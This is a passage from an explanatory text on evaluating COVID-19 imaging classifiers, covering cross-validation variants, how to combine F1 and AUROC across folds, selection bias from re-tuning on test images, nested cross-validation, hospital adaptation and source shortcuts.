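3. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained network on folds 2 to 5, which hold 160 patients. Augment, balance and select features using these 160 alone.
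4. Classify the 40 patients in fold 1 and save every score and decision.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds.
6. Combine the results.
7. Train a final network on all 200 patients, if anyone is going to use the classifier.

Step 3 needs a fresh copy of the network in each round. A network that kept its weights from the first round would already have trained on fold 2 before being tested on it.

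In k-fold cross-validation, the ratio of training to test data is k − 1 to 1. This is 80:20 for 5-fold, 90:10 for 10-fold and, here, 199:1 for leave-one-out, in which each patient is a separate fold. All 200 patients are tested once whatever k is, but a larger k requires more training runs.

*From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review of about 280 studies, counts 73 that used 10-fold cross-validation, 47 that used 5-fold and 37 that used leave-one-out. Both 5-fold and 10-fold test every patient once, and the main difference is the small gain from training on 90% of the data instead of 80%. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, also found that the number of folds had little impact in their experiments. A 2025 review, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Metastatic Gastrointestinal Cancer*, calls 10-fold more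 thorough and treats its results as stronger evidence, which such small differences hardly justify. For a network that takes hours to train, 5-fold is usually good enough.

### Which form suits a small collection

Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same share of each class, here 12 COVID-19 patients and 28 others. It suits almost any small COVID-19 collection, because random assignment can leave a fold with no COVID-19 patients, and sensitivity and AUROC are then undefined for that fold. If a researcher randomly assigns 20 COVID-19 patients to ten folds, the chance that at least one fold gets none is about 79%. With 50 COVID-19 patients, the chance is about 5%.

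Grouped cross-validation splits the data by subject, and any collection with several images per patient needs it. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier* compares three levels of grouping for prostate cancer: leaving out small patches of an image, whole tissue samples, or whole patients. For CT, the equivalents are the slice, the scan and the patient. Leaving out whole scans isn't enough, since one patient may have several. Researchers can combine grouping with stratifying by assigning patients to folds separately within each class.

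Repeated cross-validation runs the whole procedure again with new random folds and averages the results. It is worth the computation when a few unusual patients can change the score depending on which fold they land in. It adds no patients, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative collection. DarkCovidNet seems to have been evaluated on five random 80:20 splits, which differs from cross-validation because each patient has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never being in a test set.

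Leave-one-source-out cross-validation makes each hospital or collection a fold. It estimates how well the classifier would do at a new hospital, but it needs several sources that each contain both classes, which many COVID-19 datasets lack. If every COVID-19 image comes from Cohen's collection and every control from Kaggle, holding out Cohen's collection leaves no COVID-19 images to train on.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared ordinary 4-fold with leave-one-source-out cross-validation on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They trained four kinds of model on four sources at a time, estimated the AUROC by both methods, and checked the estimates against the fifth source. The 4-fold estimates of macro AUROC (the average over the diagnoses) were too high by 0.04 to 0.11 on average,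 depending on the model. The leave-one-source-out estimates were between 0.03 too low and 0.004 too high. They usually varied more from one test source to the next, but their total error was still smaller for all four models. The 4-fold scores barely differed between folds, so a reader could not have detected the overestimate from them.

### What the average estimates

Five-fold cross-validation on 200 patients produces five networks, each trained on 160 patients and tested on the other 40. A final network is then trained on all 200 patients and has not been tested. The average score across the five test folds estimates the average accuracy that the training procedure would reach if it were repeated on many samples of 160 patients from the same population.

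The cross-validation average tends to slightly understate the final network's performance, because that network has more training data than the ones trained in each fold. In five simulated classification settings with 90 to 200 cases, Bates and colleagues got 10-fold error rates that were 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points above the average true error of models trained on all the cases.

The final network may also be better or worse than the procedure's average, depending on which patients happened to be in the collection, and the cross-validated score may not reflect the difference. Bates and colleagues prove that it does not for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. For a given set of features, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the true error depends on the fitted coefficients, the cross-validated error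 depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted values), and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting. A researcher could therefore estimate the error of one fitted model just as well by cross-validating a second dataset with the same features and newly drawn outcomes.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In simulations with logistic regression, which is closer to an image classifier because it predicts a class, the score was correlated with the individual model's error, but only weakly. If two hospitals each applied the same procedure to 200 of their own patients, comparing their cross-validated scores would probably do little to show which had the better network. To find out, they would have to test the two finished networks on new patients.

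### Why the spread over folds is not a standard error

Many papers report a cross-validated score in a form such as 90% ± 4.7, where the second number is the standard deviation of the fold scores. This standard deviation describes how much scores vary between test sets the size of one fold, so it depends on the number of folds, k, and is not the margin of error of the 90%. With 200 patients and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 4.7 points over five folds of 40 and 6.7 points over ten folds of 20. Dividing by √k removes the dependence on k and gives 2.1 points in both cases, the same as √(p(1 − p)/n) with p = 0.9 and n = 200 independent patients.

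Even 2.1 is usually too small, because the folds are not independent. Any two training sets share n(k − 2)/k patients, which here means 120 of the 160 in each. Every test patient is also a training patient in the other four rounds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, study what this does to the variance of the average, which is

σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

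Here n is the number of patients and m is the number in each fold. σ² is the variance of the error on a single patient, ω is the covariance between the errors on two patients in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between the errors on two patients in different folds.

γ cannot be estimated from the spread of the fold scores, because if the patients that the training sets share happen to be unusually informative, all five scores rise together and the gaps between them stay the same. By the formula, the squared standard deviation of the fold scores, divided by k, is on average smaller than the true variance by exactly γ. Even a very small γ matters. In the example, a correlation of 0.005 between errors in different folds would double the variance and raise the standard error from 2.1 to 3.0 points.

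Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula that estimates the variance of a cross-validation result from a single run is unbiased for every kind of data. Repeating the run with new folds doesn't solve this, because the patients are the same. In their experiments with linear regression on 30 features, γ, the covariance between errors in different test folds, contributed a large part of the variance when samples were small. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ², the variance of the error on a single case, even with 20 cases per adjustable parameter.

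Bates and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can be too narrow. They simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features each, only four of which mattered, and computed 90% intervals from 10-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended coverage. A network with millions of weights trained on a few dozen COVID-19 patients also has far more parameters than cases, though the factor of 1.6 can't be applied to it directly. Their remedy repeats cross-validation inside the training folds and compares each result with the fold left out. It needs about 1,000 times as many training runs, which takes seconds for a small logistic regression but is infeasible for most image networks.

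A researcher who can't afford that can still report:

- the score and the number of patients of each class in every fold, so that readers can see whether one fold is very different;
- the four counts of the confusion matrix, added up over all folds;
- the standard error for n independent patients, described as a minimum. Bates and colleagues cap their own estimate at √k times this figure, which would be right if the whole study were worth only one fold of independent patients. In the example, the range is 2.1 to 4.7 points;
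- the standard deviation over folds, if the paper calls it that.

### Averaging or pooling F1

With folds of equal size, accuracy is the same whether a researcher averages the fold accuracies or calculates it once from the summed counts. F1 is not. Suppose there are two folds with two COVID-19 patients each:

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fold 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
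| Counts added up | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 |

The mean of the two fold scores is 0.50, but the pooled counts give 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57, even though both calculations use the same classifier decisions about the same patients.

In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz found three ways of calculating F1 in use: from counts pooled over the folds, as the mean of the folds' F1 scores, and from precision and recall averaged over the folds. Most of the papers they looked at did not specify which method was used. In one of their examples, a text classifier had to find 15 documents among 1,504, with four folds. Its F1 was 58% from pooled counts, 69% as a mean over folds and 73% from averaged precision and recall. Pooling gives the lowest figure here because 13 of the 19 false positives fell in one fold, and averaging limits their effect to a quarter of the score.

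If a classifier labels no image in a fold positive, precision is 0/0. Some software then sets the fold's F1 to zero, and some leaves the fold out. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, the mean F1 was 67% with the first method and 89% with the second, while the pooled F1 was 77%. Leaving the fold out raises the mean F1 by discarding the patients on whom the classifier did worst.

Forman and Scholz compared the methods by simulating 10-fold cross-validation a million times for a classifier whose true F1 was 80%. Only calculating F1 from counts pooled across folds gave an almost unbiased result. The other methods' errors grew as positives became rarer, so the choice matters more for a dataset like COVIDx, where 2.6% of images are COVID-19, than for a balanced one. A paper should calculate F1 from pooled counts and state that it did.

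### AUROC when each fold has its own scale

Pooling is the riskier choice for AUROC because each fold's scores come from a different network, and two networks can rank patients equally well while one gives everybody higher scores. Suppose the first network gives its two COVID-19 patients 0.9 and 0.8 and its two other patients 0.7 and 0.6. The second gives its COVID-19 patients 0.5 and 0.4 and the others 0.3 and 0.2. Each network has an AUROC of 1. In a merged list, however, the second network's COVID-19 patients rank below the first network's patients without COVID-19. The merged AUROC is therefore 0.75, because the COVID-19 patient scores higher in only 12 of the 16 possible pairs of one patient with COVID-19 and one without.

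The effect can be just as large in real data. Forman and Scholz report a classifier with AUROCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87% in four folds, a mean of 92%. Merging the scores from all four folds before calculating AUROC gave 80%. They recommend the mean, because AUROC is supposed to measure ranking, and the merged AUROC also penalises differences between the networks' score scales. A large gap between the mean and merged AUROCs is still worth reporting because it suggests that retraining shifts the scores, in which case a threshold chosen for one network may not suit the next.

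Averaging AUROC across folds requires enough patients in each fold, because AUROC is calculated from pairs of one COVID-19 patient and one patient without it. A fold with two of each has only four pairs, so its AUROC moves in steps of 0.25. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold has one patient and therefore no pairs, so researchers have to pool the scores from all folds and calculate a single AUROC.

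Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that merging the predictions from leave-one-out cross-validation causes a bias of its own. In a dataset of 50 COVID-19 patients and 50 others, leaving out a COVID-19 patient leaves 49 COVID-19 patients among the 99 in the training set, while leaving out one of the others leaves 50. A model that learned nothing from the images and only output the share of COVID-19 patients in its training set would score every COVID-19 patient 0.495 and every other patient 0.505. Its AUROC would be 0, the worst possible, instead of 0.5.

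Ordinary models' predictions also lean towards the average of their training data. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression had a mean of 0.23 under leave-one-out, and random forests, which average many decision trees, had 0.48. Austin and colleagues correct the bias by removing one random training case of the opposite class for every test case, so that all training sets have the same class mix. Across 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalysed medical models, the gain was at most about 0.02. The bias lowers scores, so it doesn't explain the very high figures in the COVID-19 literature, but it is a reason to prefer stratified 5-fold or 10-fold cross-validation for a small collection. A weaker form of the bias remains when scores from different folds are merged and the classes don't divide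 evenly among the folds.

### Two published protocols

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks for COVID-19 classification in chest X-ray images*, compared four pretrained networks on 108 COVID-19 X-rays from Cohen's collection and 299 viral pneumonia X-rays from the Kaggle set of children's X-rays. They used stratified 10-fold cross-validation and trained every network for 30 passes through the training data. They did no tuning and no early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving, because both require a validation set and they had too few images to set any aside. This was a sound decision for so few images, since no test fold could influence the settings. SqueezeNet did best, with a reported accuracy of 99.20% ± 0.01.

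The 99.2% is the average accuracy of ten SqueezeNets, each trained on about 366 images and tested on about 41. Rodrigues and colleagues also added up the ten confusion matrices, so the other figures can be checked. SqueezeNet found 105 of the 108 COVID-19 images, a sensitivity of 97.2%, and had no false positives. The true sensitivity could be as low as 92% even if all the images were independent. The table of averages gives a recall of 98.5%, which fits the average of the detection rates for the two classes, not the sensitivity for COVID-19. The reported F1 of 99.1% also fits an average over both classes, while the pooled F1 for COVID-19 is 98.6%. The AUC is also listed as 98.5%, so it was probably calculated from the decisions at one threshold.

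The ± 0.01 can't be in percentage points, although the column is in percent. Three mistakes in folds of about 41 images produce a standard deviation of at least 1.1 points, so 0.01 must be a fraction, equal to one percentage point. The F1 listed for another network, VGG-11, is 99.0%, which is impossible because it is higher than both the precision and the recall. Its recall and F1 are the same as AlexNet's, so they may have been copied by mistake.

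Rodrigues and colleagues take the small standard deviations as a sign that the results are reliable. But every fold has the same mixture of adults with COVID-19 and children without it, so a network that had learned to tell children from adults would score well in all ten. They also describe splitting the data at random by image rather than by patient.

Khan, Sohail and colleagues (2020), in *Classification and Region Analysis of COVID-19 Infection using Lung CT Images*, set aside 20% of 829 CT slices as a test set and ran 5-fold cross-validation on the rest to choose the settings. Their headline accuracy of 98.80% comes from running the finished network on the test set, not from cross-validation, and matches 164 correct answers out of 166. The 95% interval would run from about 96% to 99.9% if the slices were independent, but they may not be, because Khan and colleagues also describe dividing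 the data by image.

Their account leaves some doubt about what they tested. They report 598 training and 135 validation images in each fold. With the 166 test images, that makes 899, which is 70 more than the dataset contains. They also report that the same network had an accuracy of 97.97% without an image-enhancement step, but no whole number of correct answers out of 166 gives that percentage. It may be an average over several networks, in which case it is not the same kind of measurement as the 98.80%.

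### Signs that "cross-validated" was used loosely

The term covers everything from a full test of every patient to a method of choosing settings, so a reader has to look for the details. Several signs suggest that the reported score is not what the term implies:

- The pooled confusion matrix doesn't contain every case exactly once, as with DarkCovidNet.
- The number of folds conflicts with the stated ratio or set sizes, as in Khan and colleagues' study.
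- The paper shows the confusion matrix or ROC curve of a single fold, especially the best one.
- The researchers used the test folds to stop training or choose settings and then reported the scores from those same folds. Nested cross-validation avoids this by making the choices inside each training set.
- A "±" has no explanation, or the paper presents it as a confidence interval although it is the standard deviation over folds.
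- The paper gives F1 or AUROC without explaining how the folds were combined.
- The paper attributes the average score to a network that the researchers trained afterwards on all the data.

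## Changing the model after a poor result

When a classifier does badly on its test images, researchers usually change it and try again. Papers use "fine-tuning" for two ways of doing this. In re-tuning, researchers change settings such as the image size, the layers, the number of training passes, the preprocessing or the threshold, and report the new score on the same test images. In adaptation, they train the network further on images from a hospital where it failed. Both are in addition to the fine-tuning that most COVID-19 classifiers start with.

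Re-tuning can raise the score without improving the classifier. Adapting the classifier to a new hospital can improve it a lot there, but the new score then applies only to that hospital.

### Fifteen versions on 203 images

Silva and colleagues' work on COVID-CT shows how re-tuning affects a score, because they published the result of every version. Their starting network, EfficientNet-B3, classified 157 of the 203 test images correctly, or 77.3%. The best earlier result they list for this test set is 86.0%. They then built two designs on the smaller EfficientNet-B0, the second deeper than the first, and tried each at seven image sizes:

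| Image size (pixels) | EfficientNet-B3 (%) | Architecture 1 (%) | Architecture 2, deeper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 300 × 300 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| 350 × 350 | | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| 400 × 400 | | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| 450 × 450 | | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| 500 × 500 | | 83.7 | 87.7 |
| 550 × 550 | | 79.3 | 75.4 |

Silva and colleagues compare the highest score, 87.7%, with the earlier 86.0%. The lead is three or four images.

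The version with the highest score is probably better than average, but it probably also benefited from these particular 203 images happening to suit it. That advantage doesn't carry over to new images, so reporting the same score used to choose the version gives a result that is too high on average. This is known as selection bias.

The 15 scores average 81.1%. If the images are independent, an accuracy of 81% measured on 203 images has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The highest of 15 independent scores is on average 1.74 standard errors above the mean. So if all 15 versions had a true accuracy of 81% and made their mistakes independently, the best would still score about 86%, as high as the earlier record. If some images come from the same patient, the standard error is larger and the best score could be even higher by chance.

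Choosing between versions on a validation set would have prevented this. COVID-CT comes with one, and Silva and colleagues describe the split into training, validation and test images. But they report only test scores, and they name the version with the highest test score as the best model. All 15 percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on the 203 test images. If they did use the validation images to choose, the version they chose happened to be the one of 15 that also did best on the test images. The 87.7% is best read as the highest of 15 test scores.

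### How much of the gain was luck

The 86% figure assumes that the versions make mistakes independently, but all 15 were tested on the same images. If those images are unusually easy, every score rises and the order stays the same. One version can get ahead by luck only on images that some versions classify correctly and others don't.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the mistakes of 66 ImageNet networks. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes. A correlation of ρ multiplies the expected advantage of the best version by √(1 − ρ), here 0.63.

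The next table shows how far the best of several equally good versions would score above its true accuracy on average, in percentage points, if that accuracy is 81%:

| Versions tried | 203 images, independent mistakes | 203 images, correlation 0.6 | 10,000 images, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
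| 100 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

If Silva and colleagues' 15 versions were as similar as the ImageNet networks, the best would be expected to score about 84% by luck alone. It scored 87.7%, so some of the versions were probably better than others. The scores also varied more than expected from luck alone. Their standard deviation is 3.6 points, compared with an expected 2.8 if the versions' mistakes were independent and 1.7 if the mistakes had a correlation of 0.6. If real differences account for the rest of the spread, the best version's true accuracy is roughly 84% to 86%. That is better than the average version, but it no longer beats the earlier record.

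It is less clear that the settings caused the improvement. The deeper design scored 77.3% at 450 pixels, 87.7% at 500 and 75.4% at 550, but image size should have a smoother effect. Silva and colleagues suggest that enlarging small images to 550 pixels distorts them, which could explain the fall at 550 but not the low score at 450. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the images, so a second network trained with the winning settings might do no better than the average version. Training each version several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. Averaged over the seven sizes, the deeper design was ahead by only 0.8 points, or between one and two images.

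A metric that was not used to choose the model is a useful check on that choice. The chosen model had higher accuracy than the earlier system but a lower AUROC, 0.905 compared with 0.94.

### When each change depends on the last score

The table above covers the case where a researcher chooses all the versions before testing any of them. In practice, researchers usually re-tune step by step, basing each change on the previous test score, and the potential bias is then much larger.

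Suppose a researcher creates 101 classifiers that toss a coin for every image. On 203 test images, each scores 50%, give or take 3.5 points. The researcher reverses every decision made by the classifiers that scored below 50%, so that all 101 are slightly above it, and combines them by majority vote. The vote will be right on about 71% of the test images but only 50% of new ones. With 10,000 test images, the same procedure gives about 53% on the test images.

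If k models are chosen without looking at the test set, the largest error in their test scores grows roughly as √(log k/n), where n is the number of test images. If each model can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error for a two-class task grows as √(k/n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that this worst-case error is smaller when there are more classes. COVID-19 classifiers usually have only two or three classes, so they benefit little.

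Mania and colleagues point out that taking a vote of coin tosses resembles the common practice of building an ensemble from the models that did best.

### Does the evidence from large benchmarks apply?

Machine-learning researchers have reused a few test sets for years, apparently without much harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of everyday photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The newest models lost the least, and each point of accuracy gained on an old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If reuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen years of results on the old test sets.

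Roelofs and colleagues also studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants see their scores on a public test set during the contest but are finally ranked on a separate one. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public scores predicted the final rankings remarkably well.

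This evidence is convincing for large test sets, partly because the models are similar. Most COVID-19 classifiers also start from one of a few pretrained networks, so they probably benefit from similarity too, but the size of the test set matters more. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 items. The standard error with 203 images is seven times as large as with 10,000.

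Mania and colleagues calculated that with ImageNet's 50,000 test images, a researcher could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of that model's true accuracy. With 203 images and an accuracy of 81%, a single model's score would fall outside that range about 70% of the time.

Arora and Zhang propose a way to limit how much a test score could be inflated, even when researchers have seen earlier test scores. The limit depends on how long a description an expert would need to reproduce the model, if the expert knew the field but nothing learned since the benchmark appeared. A short description leaves little room for information from the test set. By the standard formula for such limits, a 100-bit description keeps the inflation below about 6 points on 10,000 images with 95% confidence. On 203 images the limit is 42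 points, which is too high to be useful.

The benchmark studies also mostly concern how models rank, but a hospital needs to know how many cases the classifier will miss. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on new images could be more than ten points lower even when the better models stayed ahead. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) offers similarly limited reassurance. It found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches it analysed, meaning that those searches did not replace good settings with ones that looked better in validation but did worse on new data. Even when a search picks the best settings, their validation score can still be too high.

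### Choosing on validation patients and testing once

The simplest remedy is to choose the version on one group of patients and measure it on another:

1. Divide the patients into training, validation and test sets. Store the test images where the training program cannot read them.
2. List the versions to try and the metric that will decide between them.
3. Train every version and score it on the validation set only. Choose the number of training passes, the preprocessing and the threshold on this set too.
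4. Pick the winner and make no further changes.
5. Run it once on the test set and report the result, even if it is disappointing.
6. Log every run, with the date, the settings, the set of images and the score. Publish the number of versions, including any that touched the test set.

When something goes wrong, the log lets readers estimate how much the score is inflated. If a paper reports only "87.7%", readers cannot tell whether that is the first score or the best of 15.

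A small validation set makes the choice of model settings less reliable, but it does not inflate the test score. Yang and colleagues, who created COVID-CT, were right to tune their networks on a separate validation set of 152 images. But the set's 88 COVID-19 images came from only four patients, so the settings may suit those four people better than others. More validation patients or cross-validation within the training data would address this.

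If researchers want to change the model after a poor test result, they need new patients to test it on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after use. Few COVID-19 collections have enough patients for that, but a hospital can collect more. Castiglioni and colleagues got their test set of 110 later patients this way.

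*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a method for safely reusing a test set. A program keeps the test set and compares each model's training and test scores. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ, it returns the test score with random noise added. It gives only a limited number of these noisy answers. Thresholdout is poorly suited to small COVID-19 collections. Castiglioni and colleagues' networks did far better on their training images than on held-out ones, so nearly every query would use up one of the limited answers. The noise would also have to be large to hide the effect of any single image among 203.

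### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation is not a remedy if the researcher runs it for 15 versions and reports the highest result. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first separating its two uses, choosing a model and assessing one. Nested cross-validation does both, with different patients for each. With 200 patients and 15 versions, it works as follows:

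1. Divide the patients into five outer folds of 40.
2. Set the first outer fold aside and divide the other 160 patients into five inner folds of 32.
3. Cross-validate all 15 versions on the inner folds, which takes 75 training runs, and choose the best.
4. Train that version on all 160 patients and test it on the 40 set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and combine the five test results.
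6. To get a classifier for use, cross-validate the 15 versions on all 200 patients and train the winner on all of them.

Computing the score takes 380 training runs, and producing the final classifier takes another 76. Using one validation split instead of the inner folds reduces the 380 runs to 80. The selected version may differ between outer folds, so the score measures the whole procedure, including the tuning. If every fold leads to a different version, the data probably contain too little information to choose between them.

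Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias by simulating datasets of 40 patients in two equal groups. Each dataset had 6,000 random features unrelated to the group, so every classifier's true error rate was 50%. They tuned one type of classifier by choosing the setting with the lowest 10-fold cross-validation error, and that error averaged 37.8%. In 18.5% of the simulated datasets, the lowest error was below 30%, which would look like a promising diagnostic test. For a second type, tuned with leave-one-out cross-validation, the average was 41.7%.

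With nested cross-validation, the error estimate for the first type was 54.2%, slightly too pessimistic. The leave-one-out bias that Austin and colleagues describe is a better explanation than Varma and Simon's, which is that the training sets had 39 patients instead of 40. The outer loop left out one patient at a time, and an extra patient could not have helped because the groups did not differ. In a second simulation, with real differences between the groups, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

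The bias is often much smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 standard datasets and a classifier with only two settings to tune. They compared choosing the settings once on all the data before 10-fold cross-validation with choosing them again inside each fold. Choosing once gave a lower error rate on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on breast cancer data (26.3% instead of 27.5%). The difference on thyroid data was half a percentage point, which was an eighth of all the errors.

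Varma and Simon's datasets were tiny and had thousands of useless features, which increases the effect of luck. Image collections with a few dozen COVID-19 patients probably fall between the two studies in this respect.

Cawley and Talbot also show that the bias can change which method ranks first. Three classifiers did about equally well when the researchers tuned all of them inside each split. When they tuned one with a common shortcut, choosing settings from the first five splits and reusing them for all the others, it appeared significantly better than the other two. The shortcut helped most when the method for choosing settings was unreliable. So even if two papers both report models re-tuned on their test sets, their results may still not be comparable, because one model may have gained more from the re-tuning than the other.

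### Adapting a classifier to a new hospital

A network that fails at a new hospital may need training on that hospital's images. In Silva and colleagues' tests on COVID-CT, a network trained on that dataset far outscored the one trained on São Paulo images, which suggests how much this can help. This was not strictly adaptation, because the better network did not start from the São Paulo one.

To adapt an existing classifier and measure the result, a hospital can do the following:

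1. Divide its own patients into training, validation and test sets before looking at any scores.
2. Run the unchanged classifier on the validation patients to see whether it needs adapting.
3. Continue training on the local training patients, with a low learning rate so that the weights change gradually. If there are few patients, freeze the early layers.
4. Choose the number of passes and the threshold on the validation patients.
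5. Run both the old and the new version once on the test patients and report both results.
6. If the original hospital will use the new version too, test it there again. Training on new patients can make a network worse on the old ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

Testing the original and adapted models on the same new patients matters because a poor result is often followed by a better one even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% at many hospitals, each hospital tests it on 50 patients, and those that measure less than 75% decide to adapt it. These hospitals would measure 72% on average in the first test. If they changed nothing and each tested it on another 50 patients, they would measure 80% on average, an apparent gain of eight points.

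The score after adaptation is an internal result for the new hospital, because the training and test patients share its scanners, staff and local practices, such as which patients get a CT scan. The score estimates how well the adapted classifier will do on that hospital's future patients if these conditions stay the same, but it does not show that the classifier works elsewhere. The score before adaptation is still the external result for the original classifier, and an external test of the adapted one needs a third hospital. A paper that reports only the score after adaptation and calls it "external validation" mislabels an internal result and omits the failed external test.

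Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared several ways of moving a COVID-19 classifier between four groups of English hospitals. The classifier used vital signs and blood tests, not images, and was a small neural network with one hidden layer. They trained a network at each site and tried it at the other three in three ways: unchanged, with a new threshold, and after further training on half of the new site's training data. They set the thresholds to reach a sensitivity of 0.85 on validation patients and measured the results on separate test patients. The averages were:

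| Test site | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, further training | AUROC, site's own network | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

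Further training raised the AUROC at all four sites, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. A network trained from scratch on all the local data did better still at every site except Bedfordshire, which had only 705 training patients, compared with thousands at the other sites. Adaptation may help most where local data are scarce, but the Bedfordshire test included just 29 patients with COVID-19 and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

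The gains may be smaller than they would be for an image classifier, because a blood count means much the same thing in Oxford and Birmingham, whereas scanners and file formats can change an entire image. The "unchanged" networks also used some data from the new site. Yang, Soltan and Clifton rescaled every measurement using the average and spread of that site's test patients, so that the sites would not need to share data. This uses no diagnoses, but a hospital would need data from a group of patients before it could score the first patient.

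### Re-setting only the threshold

Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from changing the threshold. At Portsmouth the new threshold raised sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.79, and further training added only one more percentage point. At Birmingham the new threshold alone did better than further training. Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, so detecting the extra cases also meant more false alarms.

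Re-setting the threshold is also much easier, because it requires only the classifier's scores and the PCR results for some of the hospital's own patients, not the weights or the original training data. To aim for a sensitivity of 85%, the hospital picks the threshold that 85% of its COVID-19 patients' scores exceed. It then measures sensitivity and specificity on other patients. With 30 COVID-19 patients, as in Bedfordshire's validation set, the sensitivity at the chosen threshold has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the hospital will need to update the threshold as more cases arrive. Yang, Soltan and Clifton suggest that a hospital could start with the unchanged classifier and adjust or retrain it as the hospital's own data accumulate.

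A new threshold works only if the classifier still ranks patients well, so the hospital should check the local AUROC first. On COVID-CT's 203 test images, Silva and colleagues' network from São Paulo had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 59%, when tossing a coin would give 50% for both. Moving the threshold might raise one, but probably only by lowering the other about as much, so this network would need further training on local images.

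## Testing on images from other hospitals

The São Paulo network failed on COVID-CT, although the same design had earlier classified 86.6% of slices correctly for new patients in its own collection. A subject-wise split stops a classifier from recognising patients it has already seen. But images in a collection can also share features unrelated to the disease, such as the scanner or the file format. A feature of this kind is called a shortcut if it predicts the label in that dataset.

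### How a classifier learns the source

Suppose a dataset's 200 COVID-19 patients come from Cohen's collection and its 200 controls come from the Kaggle set of children's X-rays. A classifier that only recognizes which collection an image came from is right about every patient, however the evaluator splits them into training and test sets. At a new hospital, every image comes from the same source, so the classifier gives patients with and without COVID-19 similar scores. Its AUROC is about 0.5, and at a fixed threshold it may classify nearly everyone as positive or nearly everyone as negative.

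Training makes this outcome likely because it changes the network's weights to reduce errors on the training images. Once the network can classify almost all of these images correctly by their source, few errors remain that could lead it to learn the fainter signs of disease.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their colleagues at the University of Washington found such shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers. According to the university's Allen School, they trained several networks on a dataset assembled the way published papers had assembled theirs. The networks did well on held-out images from that dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the score, often highlighted the image's corners, the diaphragm and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. Janizek calls it "worst-case confounding" when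 all the positives in a dataset come from one source and all the negatives from another. Methods that correct for weaker links between source and label don't work there, because neither source has both positive and negative images.

The group also trained networks on a dataset from a single region, which should have contained fewer shortcuts, but those networks did worse on outside images too. Even one hospital can create a shortcut, for example by X-raying COVID-19 patients in bed and other patients standing up.

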